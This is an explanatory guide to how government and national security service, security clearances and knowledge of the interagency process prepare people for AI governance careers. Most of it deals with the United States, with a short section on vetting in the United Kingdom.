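# Government and National Security Service as Preparation for AI Governance Work

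## Kinds of government service and the AI jobs that follow

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence. It covers laws and technical standards, the public institutions that apply them, and the rules that companies write for themselves. Civil servants and politicians do part of this work, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) do the rest. Many of those now working outside government worked for a government first. Some wrote export rules, others served as soldiers or spies, and a few ran departments.

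Advisers who recommend this route usually do so for its career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and reputation gained in one job that make a person more useful in later ones. Service also has drawbacks. Promotion can be slow, the law limits what a former official may do for a new employer, and outsiders may suspect that an official who hopes for a company job goes easy on the company. The balance of benefits and drawbacks depends a good deal on the kind of service and the next employer. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

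### What people in government do all day

Most federal employees are career civil servants, who hold non-political posts and normally stay when a new president arrives. Their work varies widely. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists examples such as designing research programmes, running experiments in a government laboratory and managing defence contracts worth millions of dollars. A civil servant at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, might check whether a new model can help with a cyberattack. Another at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, might work out which chips American firms may sell abroad.

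Political appointees are officials whom the president's team chooses and who usually leave with it. 80,000 Hours estimates that there are roughly 4,000 of them in an executive branch of about three million people, with some 225 in the White House offices. Appointees turn the president's aims into instructions. They comment on civil servants' drafts, negotiate with counterparts in other departments, and explain the result to Congress and the press. Many leave before the term ends. In June 2026, less than a year and a half after the inauguration, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks, until then the president's leading AI adviser, was stepping back from daily work and that Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, was preparing to leave. In Britain, ministers bring in only a hundred or so special advisers, and career officials run the departments.

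Congressional staff work for one member of Congress or for one committee. An intern mostly answers the phones. A policy aide in a member's personal office covers several unrelated subjects, meets lobbyists and constituents about them, and advises the member on how to vote. Committee staff specialise more, because committees amend bills and decide which go forward. Staffers almost always work for one party. Weeks of sixty hours or more are common when Congress is in session.

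Intelligence officers collect secret information about foreign governments and groups, or analyse what others have collected and brief officials on it. They can also end up doing the kind of work appointees do. INSA's *Thomas Lind*, a profile on the website of an intelligence and national security association, describes one such career. Lind held several leadership posts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, where he specialised in Chinese cyber operations, counterintelligence and foreign influence. He ran field operations overseas and taught courses. Then he moved to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, first as senior director for intelligence and later as a senior adviser leading on policy across the office, with an emphasis on national security and China.

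Military officers train and command units. Between commands they do staff work, which means planning operations, managing budgets and buying equipment. The most senior may run large agencies. General Paul Nakasone, for example, directed the NSA before he retired and joined OpenAI's board.

Fellowship programmes place outside experts in congressional or agency offices for a fixed period, where they write the same memos and sit in the same meetings as the permanent staff. Horizon, a nonprofit that runs such placements, announced in 2026 an AI Rapid Response Fellowship meant to move technical and policy experts into federal offices quickly. The government's own personnel office has run Tech Force, a comparable scheme for technologists, since 2025.

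Whether one of these jobs involves AI can change within months. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, published shortly after the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI in 2026, gives the Treasury as its clearest example. Six months earlier, the department had very little to do with AI policy. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, the Treasury secretary summoned the heads of the largest banks, and the executive order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI-discovered software flaws. CAISI, by contrast, held the agreements with frontier developers and had a mandate to lead evaluations, but the order gave its parent agency only a consulting role and let the director of the NSA make the key decision about which models count as "covered frontier models". A civil servant who joined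 CAISI in 2025 because it seemed the obvious place to learn model testing could have seen part of that work move to an intelligence agency a year later.

### Four questions about a policy job

This unpredictability is one reason careers advisers tell newcomers to worry less about whether a first job has AI in its title. 80,000 Hours suggests asking four questions to judge the career capital a job offers.

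The first is who you will meet. Policy work in Washington depends heavily on personal networks, and since nobody can tell early on which contacts will matter, the guide favours jobs that involve meeting many kinds of people. Contacts are also the part of career capital whose monetary value economists have estimated.

Another consideration is what you will learn. 80,000 Hours distinguishes knowledge of a subject, such as how chip exports work, from knowledge of how policymaking happens and how people in Washington talk and think. People can learn a fair amount about chips by reading, but the second kind of knowledge is mostly tacit, and people learn it by working in government.

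The third question is how well a job would teach you to write clearly, do research and analysis, and manage people and projects. That depends on whether anyone gives you feedback, so a less famous office with a good boss may teach you more than a famous one.

The last consideration is the strength of the credential, which depends on the institution's reputation, how hard the post was to get, and whether you leave with something to show for it, such as a published paper or a memo you drafted. A security clearance, the government's decision that a person may receive classified information, also adds to the credential because it makes its holder more competitive for other posts that require one.

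A single job can score very differently on the four factors. An intern in Congress learns almost nothing about AI but learns a lot about how an office works and meets many people. A White House post carries great prestige but ends early. 80,000 Hours rates three years as a congressional staffer above three years at a think tank as a sign of practical political know-how. It also says a post can reduce a person's options by tying them to one party. These are the judgements of experienced advisers, and nobody has measured the effects they describe. The guide warns that no single factor should settle the choice.

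Building general career capital takes years, but many people who care about AI think the most important decisions will come soon. For readers who expect those decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours recommends moving into AI-focused work earlier, through a short master's degree, a fellowship or a congressional office, where a good staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It still thinks most people benefit from building some career capital, arguing that newcomers more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful.

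### Think tanks and advocacy groups

A think tank is an organisation that researches policy questions and tries to put its answers in front of officials. Its weakness is that its staff cannot sign rules or vote on bills. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, as saying that most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments carried out their proposals.

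Former officials help think tanks reach people in government. According to 80,000 Hours, the most effective think tanks build trust with staff and officials as well as publishing long reports, so that an idea reaches the right person at the right moment. Someone who recently worked in government on the receiving end of such ideas knows what that person has time to read, and may know them personally.

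Think tanks also benefit from the chance that their people will return to government. A new administration has thousands of posts to fill and takes many of its appointees from think tanks that share its politics. A junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into government. For former appointees whose party has lost office, a think tank is therefore partly a place to wait until the party returns to power. Think tank work can also come before government service, as it did for many junior congressional staffers.

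Advocacy groups do some of the same research, but their purpose is to advance a cause, and they spend more of their time lobbying. According to 80,000 Hours, they value networking, coalition-building and persuasion. That makes former congressional staff a natural fit. Staffers know, for instance, that stand-alone bills rarely pass, and that a proposal has a better chance inside a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as the yearly defence authorisation. A party affiliation that helped a staffer in one office can hurt in another, so a group that wants votes from both parties has reason to hire from both.

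### Counting the moves to AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that investigates ties between officials and business, published a list of former Biden administration officials in the AI industry on 3 August 2026. An early version of the list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), had 98 names, and by 10 August it had more than 100. The group then identified the largest employers in a newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

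| Company | Former senior Biden officials | Where they served |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Commerce, Defense, Justice, Treasury, White House |
| Anthropic | 14 | Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State, White House |
| Meta | 9 | State, White House |
| Palantir | 3 | Defense and Homeland Security, among others |

To build the list, the researchers searched for people who worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI firm or sit on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

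Their definition of an AI firm is broad and includes chip makers, cloud companies, defence contractors that develop AI, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 36 people, about a third of the total. The figure of "over 100" is therefore well above the number of officials now at frontier companies.

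A hundred people is about one in forty of the roughly 4,000 appointee posts that exist at any one time, but that comparison is crude. The true share could be lower, because several people may fill one post over four years and the list seems to include senior career officials as well as appointees. Among senior officials, the share could be a good deal higher, because many of the 4,000 posts are junior and the group's targeted searches must have missed some people. The list also leaves out people who went to universities, law firms, think tanks or unrelated businesses, so it can't show whether AI companies took an unusual share of the people leaving.

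Not everyone on the list chose when to leave. In *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, a *Time* article, Bennett (2025) reported that Biden officials had brought more than 200 AI experts into government and that, according to former officials, the new administration had fired most of them. The Revolving Door Project concedes that the Trump administration may have pushed out some non-political officials who planned to stay, but replies that they could have found work outside the AI industry. The group wants a future Democratic administration not to rehire the people on the list for AI posts. That helps to explain why the list covers one party's officials, but it is no reason to doubt the names, which anyone can check.

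People have also moved from the Trump administration to AI organizations. Dean Ball, who helped shape its early AI policy, is joining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Paul Christiano, who worked at CAISI under both the Biden and Trump administrations, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for Trump's officials.

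Even a complete count of moves cannot show that government service caused them. People a president picks for senior technology posts tend to have had good prospects already. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under Biden held Ivy League degrees. Some of the hundred might well have reached OpenAI without working in Washington.

### What the companies hire them to do

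AI companies have more uses for a former official than a think tank does, because the government is both their customer and their regulator, and it can act against them abruptly. Axios reported that in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, in a confrontation that led to the takedown of two of its models. This power gives the companies reason to lobby, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $2.22 million, not counting the fees both paid to outside lobbying firms, according to the Revolving Door Project.

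Some of the hires manage work with government customers. Katrina Mulligan heads OpenAI's national security partnerships. She joined in 2024 after working for the US Army and, before that, the Justice Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and President Obama's National Security Council (The Washington Times, 2025). That year OpenAI rewrote its usage rules and removed a ban on working with the military, which gave it a reason to employ someone with inside knowledge of defence and intelligence agencies. At Anthropic, Joel Meyer leads work with civilian federal agencies. He previously held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security and set up its first AI task force.

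Others work on policy. Sasha Baker served at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council, the president's in-house body for security policy, and signed the introduction to OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan as the company's head of national security policy. Anthropic has hired at least three former National Security Council staff: Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. Meta's nine former government staff come only from the State Department and the White House, and they do different work. Molly Montgomery, once a deputy assistant secretary for European and Eurasian affairs, is a director of public policy. Steven Schram, another former State Department official, manages a child safety project.

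A smaller group of hires worked on chips. Frontier companies need vast amounts of computing power, or compute, and OpenAI hired two people from the CHIPS Program Office, the Commerce Department unit that subsidised semiconductor factories. Morgan Dwyer directed the construction of the office's $39 billion investment portfolio and sat on its investment committee. Benjamin Schwartz led its national security division. The Revolving Door Project doesn't describe their new jobs, but a company planning its own supply of chips has an obvious reason to want people who have read manufacturers' applications for public money.

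AI companies hire former intelligence and police officers to protect the company itself. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation into how technology firms defend themselves against foreign spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it. The number of such hires is unknown because much of the *Financial Times* account rests on a person familiar with each company's plans.

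These security jobs draw on a part of career capital that policy jobs barely use. A counterintelligence officer knows how a foreign service recruits an employee and what the early signs look like. That knowledge is useful to a company regardless of which party governs or whether the officer still has contacts in Washington. These jobs also suit people who never worked on AI policy, a group that the usual picture of the revolving door leaves out.

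The most senior recent hire, Dan Driscoll, came from the Trump administration. He resigned as Secretary of the Army, the service's civilian head, in September 2026 after 18 months and widely reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Two months later he became OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization, a role the company created for him. According to OpenAI, he will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, especially among American allies, and will help the company's teams understand what security institutions need. As secretary, he had pushed the Army to adopt cheap drones and to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a policy that suits software companies such as OpenAI. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*,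 that the hire continued a trend of recruiting significant officials to strengthen the company's relationship and business with the government.

### What the advertisements ask for

A company may create a post for a former Secretary of the Army, but most people answer an advertisement, and the requirements for policy jobs at frontier companies can be demanding. In one advertisement, for a national security policy post, Anthropic asked for at least ten years' experience in national security, in government or the private sector, and required a TS/SCI clearance that was active or had been held within the previous two years. TS/SCI means eligibility for Top Secret information plus access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. The person would design policy proposals on AI and national security, argue for them outside the company, shape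 Anthropic's rules on security risks from its products, and turn the technical staff's research on threats into proposals that officials can use.

A graduate who enters government at 22 could not meet the first requirement before 32. The private-sector alternative is narrow, because a person gets a clearance only through a government job or a firm that does classified work. Anthropic also wanted experience designing and advocating technology policy, and a demonstrated interest in a complicated technical subject, ideally AI, though quantum computing, cryptography or fusion power would do. An officer who had spent the decade on embassy security, for example, would have enough years of service and the clearance but still not qualify.

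The Anthropic advertisement is only one example from the industry, and it describes a senior post. The other employers hire people earlier in their careers. Most congressional offices ask for few formal credentials, and 80,000 Hours' account of staffers who started at think tanks implies that think tanks hire junior researchers who have never worked in government. A 25-year-old with two or three years on Capitol Hill already has much of what an advocacy group values, but would have to wait several more years, and find a way to get a security clearance, before applying for the Anthropic post.

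For people who do have a clearance, the two-year clause sets a deadline. It matches government practice, under which a former official whose clearance lapsed more than about two years ago generally needs a new investigation. An officer who leaves an agency and spends three years at a university keeps the ten years of experience but no longer meets the clearance requirement.

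## Security clearances: how they are granted, kept and lost

The government ties each security clearance to a job, so former officials do not carry one from employer to employer, although the two-year clause in Anthropic's advertisement might suggest that they do. On the last day of the job, the holder loses the right to see anything classified and keeps only a favourable record, which a later employer can use for a limited time.

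The US has three levels of security clearance (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), based on how much harm a leak could do. TS/SCI is a Top Secret clearance plus access to intelligence material called Sensitive Compartmented Information.

### From a job offer to a clearance

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND, describes a process of up to six steps that starts with a conditional job offer. An agency must sponsor the applicant for a particular post that requires access to classified information, and the applicant must be a US citizen. Officials first want to confirm that the job requires this access, because each additional person who has it could leak information.

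Companies face the same restriction. Under the contractor rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm may request a clearance only for its own employee or consultant, and only when work on a classified contract makes access essential. Firms may not build up a stock of cleared staff for later use. A firm may request a clearance for a recruit who hasn't started yet only if the recruit has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of approval. The firm also needs its own clearance, which it can't apply for itself; an agency or an already cleared contractor must propose the firm. A think tank that does no classified work therefore has no way to get its researchers cleared, even if secret material would be useful to them.

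Once an agency agrees to sponsor an applicant, they fill in a long questionnaire about past jobs, homes, foreign contacts, drug use, debts and police records. Leaving something out can do more damage than the omitted fact would, because the government is judging the applicant's honesty as much as their past. Walsh and colleagues also tell applicants to answer in their own words and not to rely on AI tools. Staff then run a first screening, which can lead to provisional approval.

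The background investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95% of these investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. DCSA investigators check records and may interview the applicant, but they don't decide the case. The intelligence agencies go further. On the *Security Clearance Process* page of their joint recruitment site, they tell applicants to expect interviews with friends, neighbours and co-workers, and at some agencies a polygraph (lie-detector) test or a psychological examination.

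An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the applicant, using 13 guidelines that apply across the government:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline describes a concern and the circumstances that can ease it. Adjudicators weigh how serious the problem was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and what has changed since. Someone who fell into debt after losing a job and then worked out a repayment plan has a good chance of being cleared, much better than someone who ignored creditors for years.

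A favourable decision makes a person eligible for access but doesn't grant it. To read a classified document, an eligible person also needs a job that requires it, a need to know that particular information, and a signed non-disclosure agreement. An export-control official with Top Secret eligibility can't read the NSA's files on Chinese hackers out of personal interest. The Defense Department counts eligible people who have access separately from those who don't, and the second group includes some who have already left.

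### How long it takes, and why the figures differ

In 2026 an industry applicant for a Top Secret clearance waited 243 days on average, or about eight months. Opening the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. DCSA presented these figures to an advisory committee on industrial security, and ClearanceJobs, a job board and news site for cleared workers, reported them.

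Government-wide figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, reports them for April to June 2026 in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report groups posts by risk, with Top Secret posts in the high-risk group and Secret posts in the moderate-risk group, along with some jobs that involve no classified material.

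| What the figure covers | Cases counted | Top Secret / high risk | Secret / moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, industry | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole process, government-wide (projected) | Fastest 90% | 146 days | 82 days |
| Investigation only, industry | All | 97 days | 59 days |
| Investigation only, all DCSA cases | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| Investigation only, all DCSA cases | Fastest 90% | 67 days | 49 days |

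Part of the difference comes from which cases are counted. In 2004 Congress set a standard that judged agencies on only their fastest 90% of cases. The council has begun to count every case, and that change alone raises the average time for a high-risk investigation from 67 days to 82. Its figure for the whole process still covers only the fastest 90%.

The mix of people also affects the averages. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, points out in an article for ClearanceJobs that the council's figures combine contractors and civil servants with a very large number of military recruits. In the table, investigating a Secret case takes about as long for industry (59 days) as for everyone (57 days), so recruits can't be shortening that stage much. If they explain the gap, it must be at the decision stage, where software now approves some simple cases automatically, and an 18-year-old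 recruit usually has a short and simple history.

The official reports don't always agree either. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March announced the fastest investigations in over a decade, with Top Secret cases taking 57 days. The next report gives 90 days for high-risk cases in the same quarter. Both figures cover the fastest 90% of cases. The lower figure probably describes the end of the quarter and the higher one the whole quarter, but the first report alone would give too favorable an impression.

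Older figures on clearance times are less reliable. GAO checked 42 timing statistics from 2024 and found 36 of them inaccurate. Most of the errors arose because DCSA, when calculating the average for the fastest 90% of cases, removed the slowest tenth again at each stage instead of removing it once and using the remaining cases throughout. This made every stage look faster than it was. At one agency, the opening stage appeared to take 28 days when it had taken 36. The error affected the reported times for 95% of clearances completed across the government, and it lasted from fiscal year 2020 until DCSA changed its method for fiscal year 2025.

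The 2026 numbers don't contain that error, but they may have other weaknesses. GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process, had no systematic way to check the data that agencies sent it. The official processing time also began only when the applicant submitted the questionnaire, so it left out as many as 15 days spent filling in and correcting the form. Despite these flaws, the trend until recently was clear. GAO found that average times for new Top Secret clearances lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

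An individual applicant's wait can differ widely from the average. Henderson gives the example that one person may wait 90 days and another, with a complication to resolve, 300. Applicants to the intelligence agencies can expect to wait longer, as the agencies give an average of nine to twelve months and warn that already having a clearance may not speed things up. These delays have prompted proposals for emergency clearances for AI experts.

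Many people can start work while they wait. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers in vetting don't need a final decision before they begin. That figure covers all federal vetting, including for jobs that don't involve classified information, and only about half of agencies had supplied data the previous quarter. A contractor can also receive temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. Intelligence material needs separate approval, so a new analyst may spend the first months on unclassified work.

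### Keeping eligibility, and what happens after leaving

Until recently the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years. It has almost entirely replaced those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's service. With a few exceptions, DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

Continuous vetting catches problems sooner, but it also creates new delays because someone must investigate each alert. The number of these cases waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Company representatives complained at the advisory committee's meeting that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new programme, and that nobody can tell them how long the alert will take to resolve.

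People who leave a cleared job lose access at once, but their eligibility can outlast the job, which makes former officials attractive to employers who need cleared staff. If the record is still current, a new employer can often avoid the long wait. The usual rule of thumb is that this works for two years, but the law is more complicated.

*The 24-Month Clock*, a July 2026 article by Jones on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, points out that the present contractor rule contains no two-year limit. That limit came from a Defense Department manual that the rule replaced in February 2021. The current test is whether the person remains eligible and has a recent enough investigation at the right level. Under a separate directive, agencies should normally accept one another's investigations for seven years and decide within five working days whether to do so. Jones also notes that leaving a job or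 being laid off doesn't count as a denial or revocation, so it doesn't trigger the one-year bar on reapplying that follows those decisions.

The two-year limit does have some official basis, however, and Jones goes too far in treating it as folklore. The contractor rule refers to guidance from the supervising security agency, which can set limits that the rule leaves out. ClearanceJobs describes a two-year window for re-entry as part of the old government-wide reinvestigation system. Some agencies have also written the limit into their own regulations. For instance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reinstatement of access authorization* allows reinstatement only within 24 months, and only for someone who has stayed with the same employer.

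Trusted Workforce 2.0, the government's reform of vetting, will bring a more generous rule for people who return after a break. According to ClearanceJobsBlog's *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*, a person away for less than 36 months would fill in a new questionnaire and give fingerprints, and would need a new investigation only if something worrying came up. After a gap of three to five years, DCSA would run selected checks. Anyone away for more than five years would start again.

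The government issued guidance on this procedure in January 2024, but the procedure needs new investigation methods and a new database before it can work everywhere. The FBI became the first agency approved to use the new methods in April 2026, and the other investigating agencies have until the end of September 2027 to follow. The council planned to add returning staff to the database in September 2026. During this changeover, how someone who left two and a half years ago is treated may depend on which agency handles the case. It is still safest for anyone leaving now to assume a two-year limit, especially as private employers may keep using that limit after the government has moved to three years.

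Former officials can't keep a clearance from lapsing on their own, for the same reason that they couldn't apply for one on their own. They need a new job that requires access to classified information. Someone who wants to keep a clearance while working at a university or think tank could look for part-time consulting on a classified contract, because the contractor rule treats consultants much like employees.

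### What a clearance is worth

People usually say that cleared workers earn more, but the companies that publish figures on this have a commercial interest in the claim. ClearanceJobs, which published a *2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report*, runs a job board that connects cleared workers with defence employers. ClearedJobs.Net, whose career guide *Clearance Jobs* says the premium is real, sells recruitment services to employers of cleared staff.

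A survey can report cleared workers' pay accurately and still mislead readers about how much the clearance itself adds. Cleared workers are more likely than others to be engineers, to live near Washington and to have military experience, all of which can affect pay. Isolating the effect of the clearance would require comparing people with the same skills in the same sort of job, and none of these job-board claims includes such a comparison.

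The waiting time gives a rough idea of how much extra an employer might pay for someone who is already cleared. Suppose a firm hires an uncleared engineer on $150,000 a year who can do nothing useful until a Top Secret clearance arrives. Over a 243-day wait, the firm spends about $100,000 on salary. It should be willing to pay up to that much extra in total, or about $33,000 a year over a three-year stay, for an equally good engineer who can start straight away. The real premium should usually be smaller, because most new staff can do some unclassified work while they wait, and it should shrink if the process gets faster.

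Clearances are fairly common. The ClearedJobs.Net guide puts the number of cleared contractors at about 1.34 million, or 31% of all cleared people, which implies a total of more than four million. A clearance shows that the government trusted someone, but not whether that person understands AI. Cleared people who can also evaluate a model or explain chip exports are much harder to find.

Some AI work requires a clearance, including building or testing models on classified networks, studying how foreign intelligence services use AI, and planning how the military will use it. *Security Clearance Information*, advice from the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy membership group, warns that most US government jobs in foreign policy, national security or economic statecraft require one. Contractors' demand for cleared workers seems to be growing as well. In a ClearanceJobs webinar, Darrell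 Eplee of the contractor Amentum called AI one of the fastest-growing parts of the cleared market and said that employers now expect some knowledge of it in ordinary intelligence and engineering jobs.

The director of the NSA now decides which models count as covered frontier models, so anyone who wants to influence that decision from inside government has a stronger reason to get a clearance.

Much AI governance work doesn't require a security clearance. Congressional aides can draft an AI bill from public documents. Think tank researchers, state legislators, technical standards writers and most people who write company safety policies work mainly with published evidence. Many federal jobs require only the ordinary background check or the somewhat stricter vetting for "public trust" positions, which involve no classified material. For people who want to do this kind of work, getting a clearance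 is a poor reason to choose one job over another.

### What it costs the holder

The most lasting burden of a clearance is the duty to protect classified information, which continues after the job ends. Everyone who receives access signs a non-disclosure agreement. People with access to intelligence material sign a further agreement that requires them, for the rest of their lives, to submit anything they write that touches on that material, including fiction, for government review before showing it to others. The standard agreement doesn't require this of people who have held only a Secret clearance, although individual agencies have their own review rules.

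The courts have enforced these agreements strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government didn't argue that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled that he had to hand over the profits because he had breached his agreement by skipping the review.

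For an AI policy researcher, delay is the more common problem. A paper on a bill before Congress is much less useful if it comes back from review after the vote. Reviewers are supposed to remove only secrets and leave opinions alone, but a careful writer may skip a subject altogether to avoid the trouble of review.

Former officials also can't cite the classified information they know. Someone who has read intelligence on a foreign AI programme may be sure that a published estimate is wrong but be unable to show it. That matters most in think tanks, which depend on evidence that readers can check. The official's judgement may well be better for having seen the secret material, but outsiders have to take it on trust. At a company, a former official can at least use that judgement to decide which risks deserve attention first.

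Some restrictions apply before the job starts. Current illegal drug use is generally incompatible with a clearance, and marijuana remains a problem even where state law allows it. Past use doesn't automatically disqualify applicants who have stopped, admit it and don't intend to start again. In 2026 the federal government moved medical marijuana to a less restricted legal category, but *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that clearance holders still may not use it unless the adjudicative guidelines change. Living with someone who uses drugs can also raise questions.

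Foreign ties matter in a field as international as AI. There is no blacklist of countries, and the government-wide guidelines don't exclude dual citizens, though some agencies may have stricter standards. Applicants must declare close or continuing contact with foreign nationals, and a large financial interest abroad can count against them. A researcher who studied overseas and still works with colleagues there may have many contacts to declare and explain.

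People without US citizenship have a much harder time getting access to classified information. In rare cases, a contractor can obtain limited access for a foreign expert with urgently needed skills, but that access doesn't cover Top Secret or intelligence information. Much of the best-known national security work on AI is therefore closed to foreign researchers.

### Revocation by the president

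The government usually revokes a clearance because of something the holder has done, such as mishandling documents or hiding a debt. Adjudicators apply the same guidelines they use for new applicants, and the holder can appeal. In 2025 President Trump instead withdrew clearances from named people by direct order.

The orders began on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, when an executive order revoked any clearances still held by about fifty former intelligence officials. The officials had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be involved in the release of Hunter Biden's emails. In March a presidential memorandum withdrew clearances and access from about fifteen political opponents and critics, including Joe Biden, former Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

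Chris Krebs's case bears most directly on private employers. Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, during Trump's first term. Trump dismissed him after he publicly defended the security of the 2020 election. By 2025 he was chief public policy officer at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company with federal contracts. On 9 April a memorandum revoked his clearance and ordered an investigation into his time in government. It also suspended the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances served the national interest.

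The direct damage to SentinelOne was small. The company told the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it would cooperate with the review (*Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*, 2025). But Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum. According to The Record, he told colleagues, "this is my fight, not the company's". Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025) reported that he wanted to focus on fighting the investigation.

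For a company with hundreds of cleared employees, a similar order could stop classified projects overnight. Employers therefore have to consider whether a former official has powerful enemies, as well as what the person knows. This matters most for people who held prominent posts. The 2025 orders mostly named former leaders, critics and lawyers, and a junior analyst who leaves quietly after four years is unlikely to attract a president's attention.

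Those who lose a clearance this way have limited legal remedies. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that an employment board could not review an agency's judgement about whom to trust. Courts have not settled whether that ruling protects a revocation meant as punishment. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington found that Zaid was likely to succeed in arguing that it doesn't, and blocked the government from applying the March memorandum to him. In August 2026 Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under Biden, announced that he would sue to recover his clearance, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

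### Vetting in the United Kingdom

British vetting follows the same basic logic as the American system. An individual can't apply without a sponsoring employer, and passing the check doesn't entitle anyone to see everything at that level. The two main levels for policy and intelligence work are Security Check, for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting includes a long interview about personal matters such as money, relationships and health.

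The British system is somewhat more open to foreign AI researchers who want to work in an ordinary government department, because foreign nationals can sometimes pass a Security Check. Departments usually look for about five years' residence in Britain for this check, and about ten for Developed Vetting. The intelligence agencies recruit only British citizens.

Under the UK's Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about their intelligence work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm. Staff who lose their clearance can appeal to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel after exhausting their own department's process. The panel can only make recommendations to the head of the department, and it doesn't hear appeals from new job applicants whom a department turned down.

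## Knowledge of how policy is made

A security clearance lets officials read secret documents, but to change a policy they also need to know who has to agree to a text, how late someone can still change it, what form a proposal should take and which office can stop it. Outsiders often know exactly what policy they want but have only a vague idea of these things.

Suppose a think tank wants the government to test every powerful AI model before its developer releases it. The president could order agencies to do this, the Commerce Department could write a rule, or Congress could pass a law. Each route calls for a different kind of document, delivered to different people at a different time.

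### A White House decision

When a policy affects several departments, the White House normally settles it through the interagency process, a sequence of meetings and written reviews. For national security policy, committees of the National Security Council (NSC) run that process. President Trump set the current rules on his first day back in office, in the memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (White House, 2025).

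The work starts in Policy Coordination Committees, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the NSC staff and write up the options. The think tank's proposal has its best chance here, because few departments have committed to a position yet. The most helpful paper is short, sets out two or three options, and explains which agency would do the testing, under what legal authority and at what cost. The chair decides which departments to invite, so an office that isn't invited may not see the text until it is nearly finished.

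The next level is the Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy. They check that the analysis is complete and can settle many issues themselves. Harder questions go to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet under the national security adviser. The principals can adopt a policy only if every voting member present votes for the same option or formally abstains. A single formal objection sends the issue to the full council, which the president chairs. The members vote separately on whether the president needs to be involved, and one dissent on that question has the same effect.

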